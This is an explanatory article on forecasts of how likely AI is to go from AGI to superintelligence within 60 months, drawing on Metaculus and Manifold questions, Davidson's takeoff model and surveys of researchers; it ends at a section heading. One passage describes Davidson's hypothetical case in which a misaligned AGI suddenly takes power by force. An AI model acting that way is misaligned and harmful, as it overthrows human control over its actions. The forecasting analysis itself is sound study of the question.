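# Probability estimates of a fast takeoff within 60 months of AGI

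## AGI, transformative AI and takeoff: what is being forecast

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the period between a stated level of AI and either a higher level or some large effect on the world. It usually starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It may end with superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all such tasks, or with an economy that grows several times faster than today's. A fast takeoff here means one that lasts less than 60 months.

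How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it begins. A forecaster could expect AGI in 2028 and superintelligence thirty years later, or AGI in 2070 and superintelligence within a week. But the two questions are related. Tom Davidson, who modelled the transition for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) that if the difficulty of building AGI is fixed, a faster takeoff implies a later AGI, because the weaker systems that come before it do less to speed up research. Davidson cares about the length mainly because a short takeoff leaves little time to react to warning signs or to do safety work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. A short takeoff also raises the chance that one company or country ends up far ahead.

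### The terms and the events they name

Definitions of AGI differ in whether they measure cognitive abilities or economic work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, using tests adapted from human psychology. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish their target, human-level AI, from "economy-level AI" and warn that the score does not directly predict automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level.

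Davidson's report sets a still more demanding definition of AGI: a system, or a collection of systems, that can "readily" perform virtually all cognitive tasks, including the thinking part of a plumber's job. "Readily" means that adapting the workflow would be profitable and that an organization could do it within a year if it made this a priority. A well-educated adult cannot do every specialist's job, so the 60 months could start much earlier under the psychological definition than under Davidson's. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a less demanding definition, known as weak AGI, which requires one system to pass a short fixed list of tests and involves no robotics.

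These differences in definition can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, however. The RAND study also finds that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions.

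Transformative AI is AI whose economic and social effects are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Davidson gives the example of a roughly tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. Because the term is defined by effects, a set of narrow systems could qualify even if none of them were general, while an AGI that regulators kept out of use would not.

An intelligence explosion is AI progress that speeds up because AI does the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument does not establish how fast this would happen, because a round of improvement might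 take a week or a decade, and later rounds might be easier or harder than earlier ones.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Many writers have since treated the singularity and the intelligence explosion as one thing; the philosopher David Chalmers, for example, opens *The Singularity* with Good's argument. The two concepts differ, though. In the looser sense, a singularity is growth in technology or output that keeps accelerating until past trends no longer guide prediction. In mathematics, it is growth that becomes infinite in finite time, a much stronger condition than fast growth. An economy that grows by 30% every year doubles every 2.6 years and stays finite at every date. But if the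 first doubling takes 8 years and each later one takes half as long as the last, the doublings add up to 16 years, at which point output is mathematically infinite. An intelligence explosion could be an enormous event without being a singularity if it ran for several years and then flattened out because chips or experiments became the bottleneck.

### From adjectives to a test

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by their rough duration. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. On that scale, five-month and five-year takeoffs are both moderate.

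In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) Even a slow takeoff would involve growth far outside modern experience. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently, and doubling in one year takes 100%.

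Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build and so arrives first, and that a somewhat worse AGI would already have a very large impact. His argument depends most on the second claim, which a comparison with chimpanzees calls into question. Chimpanzee brains are not so different from human brains, yet chimpanzees have no industry, so perhaps AI just short of some threshold is worth little and AI just past it is worth a great deal. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness or scientific ability, whereas developers optimize every generation of AI for usefulness. That seems a reasonable answer to the analogy, but it doesn't establish that usefulness will rise smoothly, so someone could accept his point about chimpanzees and still expect a fast takeoff.

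Christiano's test depends on the order of two doublings of output, not on how long after AGI they occur. If AGI arrives in 2030, slow adoption keeps growth at 3% for ten years, and output then doubles within a year, the takeoff is fast by this test, even though the economic jump came a decade after AGI. If output instead doubles between 2029 and 2033, with AGI in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034, before any one-year doubling, the takeoff is slow by the test, even though superintelligence came three years after AGI. A probability of "slow takeoff" in Christiano's sense therefore can't be converted into a probability that takeoff lasts more than 60 months.

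The meaning of "slow takeoff" has also drifted. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post reviewing Davidson's work, Scott Alexander notes that people, himself included, had been calling a transition of roughly three years a "slow takeoff". Davidson thinks the label is wrong, and Alexander compares such a transition to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slope is gradual and continuous at every point.

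### A start, an end and a clock

An estimate of takeoff speed needs a starting event, a finishing event and a way to measure the distance between them. Most forecasts use one of three pairs of events.

One pair of milestones is AGI and superintelligence. Both are levels of capability, and the gap between them is usually measured in calendar time. This pair is the closest to Good's argument. The forecast gap can be short even if hardly anyone outside the laboratories has used the systems.

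Davidson's main measure uses another pair of milestones: AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and AI that could automate 100%. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from performing it in 2020. A task counts as automatable only if AI can perform it and there is enough computing capacity to replace all the humans who do it. This measure starts before AGI and ends at about the point where the measure from AGI to superintelligence starts. Estimates of three years on each measure are therefore compatible, and someone who believed both would expect it to take around six years to get from 20% automation to superintelligence.

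The remaining pair of start and end points is AGI and a jump in economic growth. The end point is usually a growth rate, such as 30% a year in gross world product (the total output of the world economy), which economists call explosive growth. Davidson also reports the time from 5% growth to 20%, a definition that leaves out AGI. World growth last exceeded 5% in a single year in 2006, and the last five-year average above 5% was in 1974, so 5% growth would be noticeable but not unheard of.

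Davidson calls progress along the first two of these scales *capability takeoff* and the change in the world *impact takeoff*. A fast capability takeoff would produce a slow impact takeoff if regulation and safety concerns kept advanced AI out of most industries and eased only over several decades. Impact takeoff could also be the faster of the two if more advanced systems are quicker to adopt. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation blocks nearly all economic effect, and growth statistics show nothing unusual until a misaligned AGI suddenly takes power by force.

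Physical limits can also separate them. In Davidson's growth model, if technology and physical capital stay fixed, even infinite cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. Davidson considers impact takeoff harder to forecast and probably the more important of the two. The report's impact figures leave out various possible delays in adoption.

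Davidson also measures takeoff by the ratio between successive doubling times of world output, rather than in months. If doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, for example, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. Every ratio since 1913 has been under 2, and the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of roughly 2 to 3. This measure avoids an arbitrary starting point, but few people have intuitions about it.

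### Reading a probability off a forecast

Forecasters usually express a duration as a probability distribution and publish a few points from it. The duration is equally likely to be longer or shorter than the median. The 25th and 75th percentiles (the lower and upper quartiles) enclose the middle half of the probability, and the span between them is the interquartile range.

Suppose that a forecast of the time from AGI to superintelligence has a lower quartile of 10 months, a median of 40 and an upper quartile of 160. These numbers are invented. Sixty months falls between the median and the upper quartile, so the probability of a takeoff under 60 months is somewhere between 50% and 75%, and the quartiles alone can't narrow it further. A single figure requires an assumption about how the 25 percentage points between 40 and 160 months are distributed:

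- Spread evenly over the months, they give 50 + 25 × (60 − 40)/(160 − 40), or about 54%.
- Spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which suits a quantity that could be months or decades, they give 50 + 25 × ln(60/40)/ln(160/40), or about 57%.

Anyone with the full cumulative curve can skip this step, because the height of the curve at 60 months is the probability. If the upper quartile had been 50 months, the probability would be above 75%, but a reader could not tell from the quartiles how far above.

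The mean is a poor summary of forecasts like this one. If the invented forecast is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), its mean is about 330 months, or 27 years, even though the probability of a takeoff in under five years is about 58%. A small chance of a very long wait raises the mean but barely affects the median.

Subtracting the median date for AGI from the median date for superintelligence can also misstate the expected gap between them. Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios equally likely: AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2040; AGI in 2032 and superintelligence in 2033; AGI in 2036 and superintelligence in 2037. The median dates are 2032 for AGI and 2037 for superintelligence, five years apart. But the median gap is one year, and the forecaster gives a two-thirds chance to a gap of less than five years.

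Most takeoff forecasts are conditional, meaning they assume some other event has happened. Someone who doubts AGI will arrive this century can still answer the question "If AGI arrives, how long until superintelligence?" Someone who gives AGI a 70% chance by 2040, and a fast takeoff a 50% chance if AGI comes by then, gives a 35% chance to both happening. Metaculus runs explicitly conditional questions and annuls them without scoring if the condition fails, so forecasters have no reason to mix their doubts about the condition into the answer.

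### How a platform combines forecasts

The community prediction that Metaculus displays uses only each user's latest forecast and gives newer forecasts more weight. For a yes-or-no question, it is a weighted median. In Metaculus's own example, three forecasters at 80%, 60% and 20% produce a community prediction of 60%. When the forecaster at 60% withdraws, the prediction falls to 50%, although neither of the others has changed their forecast. This matters for long-running questions because Metaculus by default withdraws a forecast that its owner has not updated or reaffirmed for 10% of the question's lifetime. Some of the movement in a published takeoff figure may therefore come from changes in who is still forecasting.

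For a duration, each user draws a curve from up to five adjustable bell-shaped components, and the platform blends the curves. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, a study with several co-authors from Metaculus, write the blend as

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m f_m(x)$$

where $f_m$ is the curve of forecaster $m$, and the weights $\pi_m$ add up to one. (Their study weighted everyone equally.) It follows that the crowd's probability of a takeoff under 60 months is the weighted average of the individual probabilities. With equal weights, forecasters at 90%, 60% and 15% produce 55%. A blended median can also fall where almost nobody's own forecast is centred, if half the crowd expects six months and the other half twenty years.

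One complaint, reprinted in *Metaculus and medians*, is that users can't stake more on the questions they know best, so a bluffer's forecast counts as much as an expert's. Metaculus used to publish a second figure that used a more sophisticated model to weight users by skill. On questions resolved in 2021, this figure was barely more accurate than the community prediction, with a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better) of 0.107 against 0.108.

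The shape of the probability curves is a more serious worry for takeoff forecasts. McAndrew and colleagues examined 1,275 forecasts by 442 people about the 2022 mpox outbreak and found that a logarithmic answer scale produced long right tails, possibly longer than the forecasters intended. The curves were also too wide at the low end. A week before the deadline for the question on Canadian cases, the crowd still put a 10% probability on a total below 38, when there were already 260. The crowd still beat three simple statistical models at horizons of two to eight weeks. Those questions resolved within about ten weeks, but no one has yet scored a forecast of the time from AGI to superintelligence, so there is no comparable record of how much the tails distort the probability at 60 months.

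## Forecasting platforms on the time from weak AGI to superintelligence

Metaculus has two long-running questions about almost exactly this interval. In both, users forecast a number of months starting from the creation of weak AGI. Question 9062, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), covers the months until the first superintelligent AI. Question 4123, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Barnett, 2020), covers the months until the first superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions.

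In mid-2026, the Metaculus community's median forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence (question 9062) was 28.1 months, with quartiles of 8.45 and 117 months. From these figures, we can infer roughly a 63% chance that the transition takes less than 60 months. The forecasts themselves have several problems that matter more than any imprecision in this inference.

### Where the clock starts and stops

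The starting event has a question of its own. Metaculus opened it in January 2020 as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* and later changed the wording to "weakly general AI system". The criteria require a single software system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges who chat with the system by text can't tell it from a human;
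- score at least 90% on a test such as WinoGrande, where it takes common sense to work out what a word in a short sentence refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

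The system also has to be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the game, so four specialized programs joined together would not qualify. A demonstration is enough to show that a system qualifies, as is a confident and credible statement from its developers. If users dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing vote on it. The forecast period starts on the date when someone first publicly described the system and its abilities.

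*Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2022 entry in a Metaculus essay contest, summarizes the two end points. Question 9062 requires an AI that can do anything a human could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field. Its criteria mention designing robots that beat humans at sports and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Question 4123 requires an AI either to give superhuman answers to virtually all questions of interest or to exceed human ability in virtually all activities of interest. Superintelligence usually means greatly exceeding the best humans, but a system that only matched the best human in every field would satisfy 9062, so its bar is somewhat low in that respect.

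Metaculus will accept forecasts on question 9062 until 2150 and plans to resolve it in 2200. It will accept forecasts on question 4123 until 2200 and plans to resolve it in 2300. The answer scales start at about one day and run to 600 months for 9062 and 360 months for 4123, with an open top category for anything longer.

### The forecasts and the 60-month figure

According to the Metaculus essay, the median forecast on 28 February 2022 was 6 months from weak AGI to a superintelligent AI (question 9062) and 14 months from weak AGI to an oracle (question 4123). Forecasters gave each gap about a 75% chance of being shorter than six years. The order of the medians was odd, since the superintelligent AI has to do much more than the oracle. The oracle now has the shorter median.

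| Question and date | Forecasters | Lower quartile (months) | Median (months) | Upper quartile (months) | Inferred chance of under 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9062, November 2024 | 283 | 12.1 | 42.2 | 141.6 | 57% |
| 9062, July 2025 | 320 | 8.2 | 29.9 | 120 | 63% |
| 9062, October 2025 | 332 | 9.5 | 32.8 | 135 | 61% |
| 9062, mid-2026 | 357 | 8.5 | 28.1 | 117 | 63% |
| 4123, December 2024 | 231 | 4.5 | 19.7 | 119.1 | 65% |
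| 4123, early 2025 | 233 | 5.0 | 19.1 | 97.8 | 68% |
| 4123, October 2025 | 240 | 5.0 | 22.4 | 159 | 63% |

(Small movements mean little. The October 2025 median for 9062 was 32.6 months in one snapshot and 32.8 in another, with the same number of forecasters.)

Neither question has a 60-month threshold. Metaculus does have a series about the world "five years after AGI", which is the same span, and its users forecast things like human extinction (1%), mind uploading (4.5%) and economic growth. But the series has no question on whether superintelligence will have arrived by then. The last column of the table therefore assumes that the 25 percentage points between the median and the upper quartile spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. For mid-2026 the sum is

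$$50 + 25 \times \frac{\ln(60/28.1)}{\ln(117/28.1)} \approx 63$$

and for November 2024, with 42.2 and 141.6 in place of 28.1 and 117, it comes to about 57.

Spreading the points evenly over the months instead would give 59% for mid-2026, about four points lower than the logarithmic estimate. The logarithmic estimate is probably closer and, if anything, a little low. In the July 2025 snapshot, Metaculus also displayed the probability beyond 600 months, which was 12.1%. The crowd put about 12.5 points on each doubling of the duration between the median and the upper quartile, but fewer than 6 on each doubling between the upper quartile and 600 months. If the points per doubling were already falling before the upper quartile, more than half of the 25 points between the median and the upper quartile lay below 60 months, and the crowd's probability for 60 months was slightly above 63%.

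The median has moved much more than the 60-month probability. Between February 2022 and November 2024, the median on 9062 rose sevenfold, from 6 months to 42.2, while the probability of a transition in under 60 months fell from a little below 75% to about 57%. Over the same period, the median date for weak AGI moved from 2042 to October 2027. These changes may be connected. In early 2022, a system that passed all four tests seemed decades away, and forecasters could easily imagine that it would be close to superintelligence. Once language models were passing similar tests, weak AGI looked both nearer and less impressive, so a longer wait for superintelligence made sense. Confirming this explanation would require the forecasters' stated reasons.

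The forecasts also vary widely. In mid-2026 the upper quartile on question 9062 was about 14 times the lower one. In November 2024 the crowd on casens's question gave a 2.1% chance to a gap of less than a day and a 10.7% chance to one of more than fifty years. Some of this width may come from the logarithmic answer scale, which stretched the tails of the mpox forecasts that McAndrew and colleagues studied. But a crowd that includes both people who expect a sudden jump and people who expect a long plateau would produce a similarly wide distribution on any scale.

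### A start that waits for an Atari game

The weak AGI question was still open in mid-2026, so the period from weak AGI to superintelligence had not begun. The Metaculus median for weak AGI was then 3 September 2027, with quartiles of September 2026 and November 2029.

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge seems to be the main obstacle to meeting the criteria for weak AGI. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, wrote in February 2026 that AI models had met all the criteria except the game, according to Blockchain News. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an OpenAI agent that operates a computer, calls the question already resolved "in spirit" and also points to the game. On Manifold, a site for trading on predictions mostly with play money, one trader in the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on "no" because of the game and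 the requirement for a unified system.

Mollick's count may be generous. The SAT criterion allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and data drawn from much of the public internet very likely contains more. A strict reading could disqualify most of today's leading models, even though they would pass the exam easily. Nobody has much commercial reason to train a model without SAT papers, or to give one exactly 100 hours with a game from the 1980s, so the recorded date of weak AGI depends partly on whether someone chooses to do so anyway.

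Metaculus forecasters have a mixed record on when weak AGI will arrive. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, their median forecast was 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 about two years later, and January 2026 within roughly another year. January 2026 passed without the question resolving. The median was April 2027 in August 2025 and September 2027 about a year later. The early forecasts look far too late as predictions about AI in general, but the 2023 forecast was too early for the question's specific list of criteria.

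The list can make a takeoff look longer or shorter than it is. Apart from the Turing test, its items are fairly narrow tasks, and a system could pass them all without being able to do most jobs. The measured takeoff would then start too early, and the forecast gap would include years of progress towards what most people would call AGI. But if the Atari criterion delays resolution while AI becomes much more capable at everything else, the measured takeoff would start too late. The recorded gap could then be a few months, even if the path from real AGI to superintelligence had taken years. It could even be negative if a system met the superintelligence criteria before anyone had documented the 24 rooms.

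This second possibility has become more realistic. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said people looking back would probably date the creation of AGI to about that time. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI has to learn the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments, the model scored 99.9% with a specialized setup and 62.7% when the benchmark's organizers used their standard software. The organizers stressed that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. Abstract puzzles differ from a real-time platform game, but a system that learns new environments this well can't be far from the Atari criterion. Brockman's date and the Metaculus median for weak AGI are one year apart, so choosing between them shifts the start of the 60-month window by a fifth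 of its length.

If forecasters were consistent and weak AGI came before AGI proper, the 63% would be a lower bound on the probability for the same period counted from AGI, because less progress would remain before superintelligence. Many people quote the Metaculus figure as if it were at least a lower bound. But forecasters have not been consistent, and the bound fails if the weak AGI question resolves late or if superintelligence is defined as far exceeding the best humans instead of matching them.

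### The conflict with strong AGI

Metaculus has a more demanding question, known as strong AGI. According to the criteria copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, its Turing test lasts two hours, is adversarial (the judges try to expose the machine), and lets participants send images and audio as well as text. The system must also assemble something like a model car from its parts. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects, it must score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. It must also solve 90% of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark on the first attempt.

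The 2025 blog post *Forecasting AGI* treats this list as only a rough proxy for AGI. It argues that an AI might perform every purely intellectual task before any system passes the robotics test, and that a system could pass the whole list without being able to replace remote workers. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders put a 76% chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the system that resolves the Metaculus question AGI.

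Any AI that meets the criteria of 9062 should pass these tests, so superintelligence shouldn't arrive before strong AGI. Yet in February 2022 the medians were 2042 for weak AGI and 2055 for strong AGI. The crowd expected only 6 months between weak AGI and superintelligence, which implies superintelligence in about 2043, before strong AGI. The Metaculus essay noted the problem and assumed that forecasters meant superintelligence to follow strong AGI, in which case they weren't answering the question as written.

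In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, one participant asked how forecasts could put 11 years between weak and strong AGI but only about ten months between weak AGI and superintelligence. Another replied that people had pointed out the inconsistency at least twice before and that it "still hasn't corrected itself".

The discrepancy between these forecasts has since become much smaller. In October 2025, the median date for strong AGI was 68 months after the one for weak AGI, and the median time from weak AGI to superintelligence was 32.8 months, according to the figures shown beside the weak AGI question by Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. By mid-2026, the strong AGI median had moved up to November 2030, 38 months after the weak AGI median, and the median time from weak AGI to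 superintelligence was 28.1 months. Adding that to the weak AGI median gives January 2030 for superintelligence, still ten months before strong AGI.

Some of the remaining conflict may not reflect inconsistent forecasts. The difference between two medians is a poor estimate of the median difference, and the groups of forecasters differ. By mid-2026, 357 people had answered 9062, compared with about 1,900 for strong AGI. Robotics can explain the conflict for 4123, since its oracle could answer any question at a superhuman level without being able to assemble a model car. It can't explain the conflict for 9062, whose criteria cover anything that a human could do in 2021. The essay counts both questions as inconsistent, which seems too strict for 4123.

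Assuming weak AGI arrives on its median date gives a rough idea of how much this affects the 60-month figure. In October 2025, that median was October 2027, so the 60 months ended in October 2032. The median for strong AGI was June 2033, so the crowd gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving by then. If superintelligence can't come before strong AGI, its chance within those 60 months should also have been under 50%, but the quartiles of question 9062 imply 61%. For mid-2026, the same comparison gives strong AGI about a 58% chance by September 2032 (interpolating linearly between its median and its upper quartile of October 2036), against 63% from question 9062. The gap is now about five points, which is small by the standards of these forecasts. The closer agreement deserves little weight, however, because it came mainly from large revisions to the strong AGI date within a single year.

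### Weak rewards for being right

Metaculus users earn points and build a public track record, which gives them a decent reason to be careful on a question about an election next month. That incentive is probably weaker on question 9062, where the reward might come in 2030 or in 2200.

Someone who correctly expects a gap of forty years will see no benefit until the late 2060s, and may not live that long. Someone who expects a gap of three months could be right quite soon, but by then a superintelligent AI would exist, and people might no longer care about their scores on a forecasting website. Forecasters at both the slow and fast ends of the distribution therefore have little to gain from accuracy. It isn't obvious which way this biases the median. More likely, it just makes the forecasts less careful and leaves old errors, like the conflict with strong AGI, in place for years.

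Metaculus calculates one of its scores from the forecast that stands at a fixed moment, the "spot scoring time". For question 9062, that moment was 31 December 2021, the day after the question opened, so later forecasts cannot affect that score.

Other designs can reward long-range forecasts sooner. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that the tournament used "reciprocal scoring" for its long-run questions, which pays participants for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to think hard now, but it rewards them for finding a consensus that may be wrong. The post also notes that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries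 over to technical fields like AI, to long horizons or to unprecedented events.

People disagree about whether such crowd forecasts contain any information. In the thread *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, one commenter argued that nobody has shown crowdsourced forecasts to be valid over such long periods, least of all for an event with no base rate. On this view, the forecasts are noise, however honest the forecasters are. Another commenter replied that the forecasts should be compared with the alternatives, and would trust Metaculus over a Twitter feed or a newspaper opinion piece. They added that some people had anticipated the previous five years of AI far better than most, including people who were asking in late 2018 or early 2019 whether text prediction might scale to general intelligence.

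That answer is good evidence that AI progress isn't pure chance. It is weaker support for a community prediction, because averaging a crowd mixes the few who anticipated the progress with everyone who didn't, and no forecaster yet has a score on this question that could separate the two groups. Scores would start to become available soon after weak AGI arrived. If that happened in September 2027, the crowd's lower-quartile estimate could be checked by mid-2028, and forecasters would know by September 2032 whether superintelligence had followed within 60 months.

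### Manifold's six-month takeoff market

Traders on Manifold have bet on when a much faster takeoff will occur. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* requires both a superintelligence and significant social, political or environmental disruption caused directly by a superintelligence, all within six months of the first AGI. A system counts as AGI when experts generally agree that it is one. The bar for disruption is fairly low. One or two examples from a list are enough, and the list includes mass layoffs and solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics.

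In March 2025 the market had 16 traders. The price of "before 2030" was 42% and that of "after 2030 / never" was 76%, a total of 118%. The two outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. (Taken literally, neither includes the year 2030 itself, so the total should be a little less.)

A trader could have profited from this. A bet against "before 2030" cost 58 units of play money and a bet against "after 2030 / never" cost 24. At least one of them had to pay 100, so buying both for 82 guaranteed a profit. But the market runs until 2032, and a 22% gain over about seven years is less than 3% a year, in a currency that can't be cashed out, which is probably why nobody made the trade. Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but that average is little guide to the accuracy of a market with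 16 participants and a distant end date.

By February 2026 there were 20 traders, and the price of "before 2030" had fallen to 20% while "after 2030 / never" had risen to 84%, for a total of 104%. After rescaling to 100%, the chance of a six-month takeoff before 2030 fell from about 36% to about 19% in eleven months. With so few traders, a handful of trades could cause such a change. Manifold also still showed prices of 1.3% for a fast takeoff before 2025 and 1.2% for one before 2026, although both dates had passed and the later deadline should be at least as likely to be met as the earlier one.

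The price of "before 2030" combines the chance that AGI arrives in time with the chance that a six-month takeoff follows, so even perfectly coherent prices wouldn't give the probability that a takeoff is fast. A price of 20% could mean that AGI before 2030 is nearly certain and one takeoff in five is that fast, or that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving in time and half of takeoffs are that fast.

Dividing the rescaled 36% by the chance of AGI before 2030 gives the chance of a six-month takeoff if AGI arrives by then. *Forecasting AGI* reports that in early 2025 a different set of Manifold markets put the chance of AGI before 2029 at 57%. The chance before 2030 must be at least as high, so at most about 62% of AGI arrivals before 2030 would lead to a six-month takeoff. On Metaculus, six months has been below the lower quartile of question 9062 in every snapshot since November 2024, so forecasters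 there gave a takeoff that fast less than a 25% chance. The two sites use different definitions, and the Manifold ceiling is weak evidence because it is a ratio of two noisy market prices.

One other Manifold market does condition on AGI, as judged by polls of users. Every month, users answer a poll on whether weak AGI exists, and from September 2024 they were also to answer one on whether weak superintelligence exists. The polls leave both terms undefined, except that the systems don't need to manipulate the physical world. The market counts from the first month in which more users answer yes than no about AGI, and resolves to "no" if seven or more months pass before the same happens for superintelligence. When the market opened, a third of respondents already believed that weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a majority in February 2025.

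The market's creator presented this as more scientific than letting one person choose the criteria. It avoids the Atari problem, since voters can use their judgment. But it measures the time between two changes in voters' opinion. Voters could take years to accept that AGI existed and then recognize superintelligence within weeks, or raise their standard for superintelligence each time AI improved.

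### AI forecasters

AI systems are now among the best forecasters on ordinary questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had concluded that AI systems matched superforecasters on a regularly updated set of questions. It would be natural to have them forecast question 9062 as well.

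According to a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post based on conversations with people at that institute, the institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions and seemed not to grasp the concept fully. The institute's experts thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

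This weakness may not be the most serious one for question 9062. Hardly anyone doubts that some system will eventually pass the weak AGI tests. In August 2025, Metaculus users gave only a 2.3% probability to a date after 2200, so the condition adds little uncertainty to the forecast. The weakness matters more for questions whose condition may well not be met, such as how fast a takeoff would be if AGI arrived before 2030.

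The time horizon is a harder problem. The Metaculus Cup's questions resolve within a season. Developers can also test a bot on past events by giving it only the information available at an earlier date, then adjust its instructions and try again. They can't do this for the time from AGI to superintelligence, because there is no past case. The Astral Codex Ten post mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but its forecasters were human.

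Forecasts of AI progress have a poor record even over short periods. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, both human and AI superforecasters underestimate AI progress like this every year. One explanation is that forecasters usually start from historical frequencies and adjust a little, which has worked less well for AI than simply extrapolating scaling trends. If the forecasts on question 9062 are biased in the same way, the true chance of a transition in under 60 months is higher than 63%.

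Some experts who spoke with the post's author see no special problem, because AI capabilities tend to advance together. A string of misses between 2022 and 2026 could therefore amount to one large mistake, with no reason to expect the next one to be in the same direction. There is also no simple way to correct an AI forecaster for the bias. The institute's experts said that a system told to adopt the view of people who expect very fast progress just raises its numbers on every AI question, without working out what that view implies for each one.

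## Surveys of AI researchers on what follows human-level AI

AI researchers have given much lower odds of a fast takeoff than Metaculus forecasters have. In four surveys between 2012 and 2023, researchers assumed that human-level AI would exist at some point and estimated the chance that far better AI would follow within two years and within thirty years. The median for two years was 10% in all four surveys, and the medians for thirty years ranged from 50% to 75%. Nobody asked about five years, but the answers suggest roughly 15% to 30%, compared with 63% on Metaculus.

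### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a system that can do the work of most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked respondents to assume that such a system would exist at some point, and to estimate the probability of machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" within two years of that point and within thirty years of it.

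| Group | Responses | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
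| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The overall median of 75% for thirty years is higher than the median in three of the four groups because 72 of the 170 responses came from the AGI conferences, whose participants believe the field should return to building general intelligence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, objects in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts in AI. That group gave the lowest thirty-year median and tied for the lowest two-year median. Readers who prefer its view would use 5% for two years and 50% for thirty years, although 29 people is a small sample.

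The means across all respondents were 19% for within two years and 62% for within thirty. The two-year mean is almost twice the median because a minority assigned a high probability to a very fast takeoff. The thirty-year mean is below the median because some respondents doubted superintelligence would arrive even by then.

### The AI Impacts surveys

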